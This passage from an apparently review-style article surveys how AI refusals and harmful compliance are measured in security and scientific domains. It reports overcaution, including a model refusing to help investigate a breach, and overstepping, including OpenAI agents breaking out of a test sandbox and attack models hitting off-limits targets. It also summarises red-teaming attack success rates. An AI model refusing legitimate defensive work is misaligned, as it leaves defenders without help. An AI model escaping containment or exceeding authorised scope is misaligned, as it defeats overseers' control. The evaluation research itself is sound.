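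The team also trained classifiers to predict which requests the models would refuse. A classifier that used only the presence of attack-related words or a claim of authorization scored 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used embeddings of the whole requests scored 0.83. So refusals seem to have depended more on a request's resemblance to harmful material than on particular words.

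Saying that the work was authorized didn't help. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization, for example by saying that the user was on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models treat such claims as a trick because attackers often pretend to be security researchers. When the team removed the claims, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence of the claims' effect than the raw comparison, since the tasks stayed the same. However, the team describes rephrasing the requests that the models had refused. If it resent only those, the rate could not have risen, and some of the fall may be chance variation between attempts. The 50% refusal rate for requests with both a claim of authorization and an attack-related word appears to rest on about ten requests.

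The study also can't show which model was best at telling defenders from attackers, because it included no attackers. Llama's low rate could reflect good judgment or a willingness to answer almost anything.

### Agents that fail without refusing

Campbell and colleagues expect over-refusal to do more damage in autonomous agents, which may be unable to rephrase a request or fall back on manual work. In *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, David and Gervais (2026) tested agents on 30 small tasks in a sandbox isolated from outside systems. The agents had to find a planted flaw, check whether an attacker could reach it, demonstrate it, confirm that a fix worked, or write a report.

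They compared four standard open-weight models with versions that other developers had altered to remove refusals. If refusal training hinders legitimate security work, the altered versions should do better. Each percentage below comes from 150 runs.

| Model | Success, standard version | Success, altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.3% | 2.0% |

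The altered version of the fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, couldn't reliably give commands in the required format.

Neither version of the larger Gemma model refused anything or took an unsafe action in its runs. Counting refusals would have shown no difference between them, although one succeeded 21 times and the other once.

David and Gervais warn against concluding that safety training weakened the standard Gemma models. The altered Gemma models also did better on ordinary coding tasks, so the gap isn't specific to security, and for Qwen the gap was reversed. Removing refusals can change other abilities too, and the altered versions may differ in how their makers compressed them or formatted their messages. The interface also affected results in early trials, where several standard models failed mainly because of the format of their commands, so the researchers switched to a system with looser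 format requirements for the full experiment.

David and Gervais therefore recommend recording refusals, unsafe actions, tool errors and the quality of the agent's evidence separately. An unfinished task is a sign of over-refusal only if the record shows that the agent declined or held back. Otherwise, the agent may not have been capable enough. None of the models could do the hardest tasks, which involved demonstrating a flaw or verifying a fix.

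### Scoring the request and the response separately

Scale AI's test of six models, mentioned earlier, measured the opposite error, helping an attacker. The violation rate was 44% for the most permissive model, which was open-weight, and below 16% for every leading closed model. Scale sells this kind of testing to AI developers, businesses and government bodies, so it benefits when people think models need it. Campbell and several of his colleagues also work at Scale.

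The prompts covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. A judge model marked a response as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. A response not marked as a violation may be a refusal or a harmless general answer, so a violation rate of 44% is compatible with any refusal rate from zero to 56%.

In their wider red-teaming work, Oathout and colleagues score the user's request and the model's response separately. Graders judge the request before they read the response, because a dangerous answer makes a prompt look more malicious. They then judge how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. For example, a working vulnerability scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user had named a target. With a refusal rate, both responses would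 be recorded as the same failure, or it would be unclear that the model might have been right to help with a simpler version of the first request.

The graders give no credit for cover stories. If a user claims to be a penetration tester (someone a company pays to attack its own systems), the graders still score the request on what the user is asking for. This seems to conflict with Campbell and colleagues' complaint that models don't take authorization into account, but the two are compatible if proof of authorization comes from outside the user's message, since anyone can claim to be authorized.

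### Checking the user instead of the prompt

AI companies now offer that kind of proof by vetting customers. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* listed three levels: the standard GPT-5.5, the same model with safeguards adjusted for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for authorized attack testing. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers in August. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less and perform better on some specialized security tasks. Customers must verify their identity, accept monitoring and limits on use, and sign legal statements.

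OpenAI measured how often its models completed advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

OpenAI presents the 95% completion rate as an improvement. On an ordinary refusal test with the same requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber would rank last and be rated unsafe. Both interpretations ignore who is asking, and the high rate is an improvement only if the vetting works. The table also shows that removing the filters raised completions by only half a percentage point, so most of the refusals on these requests come from GPT-5.6 Sol itself.

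Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Individuals can apply for the lowest, Defense Access, with identity documents and a description of their work. Red Team Access is only for organizations, which have to provide evidence such as professional accreditation or a record of past testing. Specialized Access is for testing critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. The program's rules imply different correct responses to the same request:

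| Request | General access | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch a known flaw | Help | Help | Help | Help |
| Analyze captured malware | May block | Help | Help | Help |
| Develop an exploit for an authorized test | Block | Block | Help | Help |
| Attack a power grid's systems in an authorized test | Block | Block | Block | Help |
| Help with extortion | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

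Only in the bottom row does a harm prompt have one correct answer. Anthropic also bans mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent, at every customer tier. A refusal rate is meaningful for these categories even in a model for vetted users. In the middle rows, a refusal rate can be interpreted only if the tester specifies the access level.

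The response can also depend on an account's history. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, a general model, so that the company can make it refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A tester who sends hundreds of harm prompts from one account might be flagged and then measure stricter behavior than a new customer would see.

OpenAI has also measured whether a model meant to help with attacks stays within its authorized targets, instead of measuring refusals. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a test of the model, which was released in November 2026. The test gives the model a hard assignment surrounded by easy targets it has no permission to touch. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked an off-limits target in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its limits in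 every run.

This is a better test of an agent working for an honest customer than any refusal rate. But it works only if the customer has the right to authorize the targets. If a criminal with a stolen account lists somebody else's network as the target, an agent could stay within its scope and still carry out the crime.

### The defenders' complaint and the developers' reply

The incident behind OpenAI's test is also defenders' best-known example of a harmful refusal. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bianco (2026) reports in *The safety penalty* that Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate. Switching to GLM-5.2, a less restricted open-weight model, delayed the company's response.

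Bianco, who writes for Cisco's threat research group Talos, argues that most organizations couldn't have made that switch during a crisis. He advises security teams to monitor how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback. Cisco makes Foundation-Sec, so it may gain from this advice. However, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates across the leading models.

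The developers accept much of the complaint. OpenAI acknowledges that its filters can block legitimate defensive work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the company's general models deliberately block most cyber work to limit what attackers can do. The company tries to reduce mistaken blocks on secure coding, and defenders who need more access can apply for it. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes making safeguards both strong and precise enough as a major challenge.

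Vetting helps most when a team has applied in advance. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, which is quick for routine work but too slow for a company that has just discovered a break-in. Approved users may still get some refusals. Vetting also gives AI companies a say in which defenders can use the strongest tools, a concern that Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raised in June.

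Bianco adds that attackers face no such penalty, because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Scale's 44% figure supports his claim that such models are available. Still, hundreds of the attackers Anthropic has banned chose Claude despite its safeguards, so restrictions on the leading models probably hinder attackers somewhat.

### What a domain set needs besides harm prompts

A security domain set should pair each dual-use harm prompt with a legitimate request on the same topic. Oathout and colleagues write four versions of a prompt on the same topic and check that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. The useful result is the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and legitimate requests. A model that refuses 90% of the harmful requests and 85% of the legitimate ones barely distinguishes them, while a model that refuses 80% and 10% distinguishes them much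 better, even though it refuses fewer harmful ones.

The tester also has to supply the context that determines the right answer, and put it where a real product would. This includes running tests for vetted customers at their access level and, when testing an agent, defining which systems it may touch and recording what it does. Some prompts should include false claims of authorization, so that a model can't score well by accepting every such claim.

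The developer and the testers have to agree before the test on which uses are allowed. They can start with uses that are forbidden to everyone, then decide what to allow at each access level. If they leave these decisions to a judge model, its labels may be consistent but not match the product's rules.

A language model could easily write many of these matched requests, but filters like CySecBench's would remove the legitimate request from every pair.

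## Does generating prompts from domain knowledge close the gap?

A domain source can add threats that a general list omits, but only if it lists threats and not just topics. Three recent projects had a language model write prompts from catalogues of software flaws and attacks, official lists of scientific hazards, and a general encyclopedic database, respectively. Other researchers started from written rules, a developer's safety claims, or the needs of a single application.

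### How much of the list can a model write?

ASTRA, which supplied most of the supply-chain prompts in the thirteen malicious-code sets, came out of Amazon's 2025 Nova AI Challenge, where some teams hardened coding assistants and others attacked them. Xu and colleagues built one knowledge graph (a network of linked concepts) for writing secure code and another for giving advice about software security. The first draws on the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of nearly 1,000 kinds of software flaw, and the second draws on MITRE ATT&CK.

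Testing every entry in every setting would take too long, so the team described each code request along six dimensions and each advice request along eight. The code dimensions include the kind of flaw, the kind of program and whether the user wants new code or changes to existing code. Each dimension is a tree, with broad classes at the top and specific cases at the bottom. A prompt combines one specific case from each tree.

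People wrote the upper layers. Xu and colleagues tried having language models write them, but the models often produced far too many categories or too few, and sometimes left out critical ones. This is direct evidence that a generator can cause gaps when it writes its own list of categories.

Models were more useful at the bottom of the trees, where there are too many cases for people to list. Even there, a small model simply asked for the safety problems of an email assistant produced only about 30 distinct ones and repeated many of them in different words. Listing about 20 aspects of the subject first, and then problems under each, raised the total to about 260. A judge model decided which problems were distinct, so the exact figure is uncertain, but judging errors alone are unlikely to explain a ninefold increase.

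*SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also used starting points chosen by people. It has 3,000 prompts, 500 each for biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. Experts picked hazardous terms from documents issued by the US government, the United Nations and other bodies. In chemistry, for example, they took only materials with the highest danger ratings in a fire-safety standard. The team added alternative scientific names from reference databases, and GPT-4o-mini wrote new prompts about the terms.

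*RiskAtlas* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) relies much less on experts. It takes topics in medicine, finance, law and education from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. It starts from a few broad topics, such as disease and medication, follows four kinds of link to related ones, and keeps those with Wikipedia articles in enough languages. A model then writes prompts about each topic for each of ten harm categories.

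RiskAtlas takes its ten harm categories from JailbreakBench, a general set, so it combines a field's vocabulary with a list of harms for general chatbots. A threat specific to hospitals would appear only if it happened to come up under a broad category such as fraud. ASTRA and SOSBench start from things already identified as dangerous, so they are more likely to include threats specific to the field.

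### Do the prompts cover the source evenly?

ASTRA began with 3,000 prompts spread evenly over its graph for code. A group of models and code analysers judged the responses. Later rounds drew more prompts from the branches where failures were common, but still chose a fixed share at random. This is a sensible way to find many failures with few prompts, but it is less suitable for measuring coverage, because a rare but serious threat may get very few prompts if earlier systems handled it well.

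The public ASTRA set averages about 49 prompts in each of its 41 technique families. Each prompt has a note explaining why the request is harmful, and Young and Moody found no other malicious-code set that provides this. These notes make it much easier for a reviewer to check which threat a prompt is meant to test.

SOSBench's sampling rule does more to even out coverage. Three small models answer each prompt, and a term counts as fully covered once all three have given a harmful answer to the same prompt about it. SOSBench generates new prompts only for terms chosen at random from those not yet fully covered, so a few productive terms can't dominate the set.

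Jiang and colleagues exclude prompts about a term if none of the three small models gives a harmful answer to any version. They reason that stronger models would probably refuse such requests too, or wouldn't know the answer. But the small models have only seven to nine billion parameters, and they may fail to give a harmful answer because they don't understand a subject that a much more capable model might understand very well. The rule is therefore most likely to exclude the hazards that require the most expertise.

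The equal split between fields is useful because results vary so much by field. GPT-4.1 violated the test's safety policy on 31% of the chemistry prompts and 85% of the pharmacology prompts, so its overall rate of 50% describes neither field well.

To show that SOSBench is broad, the team compared the embeddings of 300 of its prompts with those of 300 each from AdvBench and StrongREJECT, and found that SOSBench's were more spread out. This is evidence that the prompts are diverse, but it doesn't show that they cover the relevant threats. The set may also be less specialized than its sources suggest. GPT-4.1 classified 28% of the prompts as naming the hazard in plain language and fewer than 10% as requiring professional-level knowledge to understand.

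RiskAtlas kept prompts that read fluently and that a safety classifier rated as harmful, but it didn't check them against the field's own priorities. Among the medical prompts that remained, physical harm was the smallest of the ten categories, at 4.7%, and privacy was the largest, at 14.1%. A hospital would probably want more prompts about physical harm to patients. The prompts' average harmfulness score was above 95% in all four fields, but the score came from the classifier that had selected them, so it couldn't have been much lower.

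### What did the tests find?

ASTRA's attacks on five hardened coding systems succeeded more than 70% of the time in the security advice test and more than 50% of the time in the secure code test. Success meant that the system helped with a harmful request in the advice test, or wrote insecure code for an ordinary request in the code test. These rates are not comparable with those from ordinary refusal tests, because ASTRA also adapted its prompts to each system's weak points.

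Xu and colleagues also compared three ways of protecting a coding model, using requests likely to produce flawed code and completely harmless ones:

| Protection | Refused risky coding requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filter | 61% | 46% |
| Training that disrupts unsafe answers | 68% | 58% |
| Training to reason about safety rules | 2% | 0% |

The model trained to reason about safety rules refused almost nothing, but attacks on it succeeded only 13% to 17% of the time, depending on the type of task. With the filter, they succeeded 15% to 44% of the time. Ranking the defenses by number of refusals would have put the model trained to reason about safety rules last, even though its protection was the most consistent across task types.

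SOSBench provides more evidence about specialist models. Six models trained for scientific or medical work gave violating answers to between 59.3% and 91.5% of its prompts. The 26 general models ranged from 10.6% to 87.8%. Four of the specialists each have one main field among the six, so their results show whether they did worse there than elsewhere:

| Specialist model | Main field | Violations in that field | Average in the other five |
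|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | Biology | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| ChemDFM | Chemistry | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Med-LLaMA3 | Medicine | 68.6% | 76.5% |
| PsychoCounsel | Psychology | 63.2% | 61.4% |

Three of the four specialist models did better in their own field than outside it. Chhabra and colleagues' medical, legal and financial models seemed to do the opposite, but that study took its general prompts from AdvBench, where the harm is blatant, whereas all of SOSBench's prompts are about technical hazards. The difference suggests that these models have trouble with technical requests in general, not just those in their own field.

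That interpretation is tentative. The six fields aren't equally difficult, and several general models also had their lowest violation rates in chemistry. The study doesn't pair each specialist with the general model it came from, so it can't show how much specialization contributed. The study also used small models' failures to select the prompts, so the rates are stress-test results and don't estimate how often scientists' models do something harmful.

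RiskAtlas's plainly worded prompts, tested before a later rewriting step, succeeded 15.2% of the time on average across six general models, compared with 5.2%, 6.9% and 23.9% for three general prompt sets. Adding medical or legal terms to general harms therefore didn't reliably produce a harder test.

A training experiment by Zheng and colleagues supports this. A small Llama model with little safety training complied with 81% of these prompts. After the team trained it to refuse 200 prompts from AdvBench, it complied with 11%. General safety training can evidently carry over to another field when the requests are explicit. Training on a different general set, Do-Not-Answer, reduced compliance only to 36.5%, so the choice of general set matters.

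### Starting from rules and safety claims

Professional rules and sector policies are another possible source of prompts. Zheng and colleagues describe TRIDENT, an earlier test covering finance, medicine and law, as relying heavily on people to curate its prompts, which makes it hard to enlarge. A model can instead write prompts directly from the text of a policy, as Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) do in *PolicyAlign*, though to train models rather than test them. They point out that new policies often appear before anyone has collected good examples of violations, so the method can respond quickly to a new risk. But they warn that the prompts vary in quality, particularly in new or specialized fields that the generator doesn't know well, which are the fields where a developer would most want the help.

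A model's own documentation can also serve as a list. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) examined the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which are the developers' published accounts of each model's abilities, risks and safety tests. They found 56 claims about self-harm, violence and bias, but only 29 could be tested by sending the model prompts. Most of the others concerned internal behavior or evaluations that an outsider can't repeat.

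Three researchers then searched for SORRY-Bench prompts that tested each of the 29 claims. They found at least one prompt for 17 claims (59%). The prompts they searched came from the same three areas as the claims, so comparing category names would have suggested complete coverage. This is the most direct measurement of coverage in any of these projects because the team finalized the list of claims before matching prompts to it.

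Both models refused more than 95% of the 97 original prompts. Moshood and colleagues then tested 1,836 versions with small automatic changes in wording. Three judge models flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but complied with the new version. Human reviewers could confirm in only 19 of these cases that the new version kept its harmful meaning and that the model had really helped.

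The error rate is high partly because real failures were so rare that even a fairly accurate judge would produce mostly false alarms. Of the two models' 3,672 responses to the altered prompts, only about 0.5% were confirmed failures, while 293, or about 8%, were unconfirmed flags. A study without human checks would have reported 16 times as many failures.

The 19 confirmed cases contradicted six of the nine covered claims that a refusal test could check. But developers decide what to put in a system card, and if the card makes no claim about tampered software packages, this method won't produce a test for them.

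### A risk list for one application

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), written mainly by staff at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, suggests building the list around a single application. It advises developers to start with published lists of risks, work out what each risk would mean for their own product, and ask legal, technical, product and compliance staff what is missing. A manufacturer of aircraft parts, for example, may care little about hateful content but a great deal about incorrect technical answers, while the priorities might be reversed for a companion chatbot.

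The advice also usefully limits detail, since developers should split a risk into smaller categories only if they would respond to them differently. For a coding assistant, this would be a reason to separate tampering with a package from tampering with a build system, since different people and controls protect each.

In a pilot, the agency tested two chatbots before their public release. The three main categories on its list were undesirable content, specialized advice and political content. Political content mattered because citizens expect the public service to be neutral. The team could leave out tests that didn't fit an application, such as medical advice tests for a chatbot that teaches biology.

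The pilot used 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 variants made by applying known attack templates to them. The variants tested whether the chatbots' safeguards withstood these attacks, but they added no new threats. Goh and colleagues report that the tests revealed risks early enough for developers to address them, but their account gives no scores, so it doesn't show whether the custom list found more than a general one would have. The tests were also designed around what an average or reasonably knowledgeable user might try, who poses a much weaker threat than an expert attacker with a coding agent.

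### Would the same generator have done worse with a general list?

A fair test of whether domain knowledge helps would have one generator write two equal-sized sets of prompts, one from a general list of harms and one from a domain source. The same specialist model would answer both sets, and the same judge would score the answers. No published study appears to have run this test.

The available comparisons change too many things at once. RiskAtlas and the general sets it was tested against had different writers, and all six models tested were general ones. ASTRA's main comparison is with its team's own earlier system. Jiang and colleagues note that GPT-4.1's violation rate can be as low as zero on AdvBench, compared with 50.3% on SOSBench, but a different judge scored each set. Both judges agreed with human labels on roughly 85% of SOSBench answers, so the change of judge probably doesn't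 explain the whole gap. The sets also differ in age, wording and how their makers selected the prompts.

The closest study, *HEV Generative Sandbox* (Liu, Hou et al., 2026), used DeepSeek to write about 1,000 questions for each of six settings, based on texts from that setting, such as legal documents, medical conversations or encyclopedia articles. The legal setting had 2.97 times the risk exposure of the encyclopedic one. Because DeepSeek wrote all the questions, the difference can't be explained by a change in the question-writing model.

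But none of the six sets came from a general list of harms, and the team tested only general models. One of them, DeepSeek, may have answered questions it wrote. The kind of user mattered at least as much as the setting. The risk with simulated attackers was 4.3 times the risk with users in the most protected condition.

### What can a domain source still miss?

Prompts generated from a source can still miss threats that the source omits. ASTRA's security-advice prompts draw on ATT&CK, which has no entry for agents that plan their own attacks. RiskAtlas's popularity rule removes obscure topics, which may include the build tools and small packages that attackers tamper with. Official hazard lists identify dangerous materials but contain little about who might want them or why, so a developer would still have to add the actors and purposes to turn such a list into a threat model.

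Prompt sets can also fall behind their sources. MITRE can add a new technique to ATT&CK, but a prompt set made from last year's version won't change unless somebody regenerates it. The generator's training data has a cutoff date too. A set's makers should record the source version and generator they used so that later users can see what is missing.

A judge model may have the same knowledge gaps as the generator. ASTRA's judge for secure code was a small model trained to imitate a code analyser, with explanations written by Claude. On code from the model trained to reason about safety rules, four out of five of its alarms were false (20% precision). General tools can be worse. When Jiang and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on SOSBench answers, OpenAI's moderation tool was right 44% of the time and a search for refusal phrases was right 64% of the time.

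Human reviewers help only if they know the field. Xu and colleagues relied on a model to confirm their results for security advice, partly because their human annotators struggled with obscure threats. SOSBench got its human labels from its own authors. MedSafetyBench asked independent practitioners to review its prompts, but few other projects have done so.

### Who should be able to download the prompts?

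A detailed domain set could also help attackers. The prompts don't contain the answers, but attackers could combine them with published results to learn which kinds of request a model is likely to fulfil. Yet Young and Moody report that none of the thirteen malicious-code sets restricted access at first release, and none had a documented policy for removing dangerous material. At least one set seems to have restrictions now, because their entry on MOCHA describes test prompts that require an access request and training prompts available only from the set's makers.

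Newer projects differ in how openly they release their material. ASTRA's prompts are openly available under a permissive license, and Zheng and colleagues have released RiskAtlas's code and data. The SOSBench team says it will give the full set only to verified researchers. Young and Moody recommend that developers consider access requests for prompt sets likely to produce working malware, and they use this approach for their own first collection.

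Restricting access to prompts makes outside checks harder. Young and Moody could compare the thirteen sets only because the sets' makers had published so much about them, and the audit that found near-duplicates in AdvBench required access to the prompts. A reasonable compromise would be to restrict the prompts but publish the threat list, the version of each source and the number of prompts for each threat. A company choosing a coding model could then check a set's coverage without seeing the prompts.
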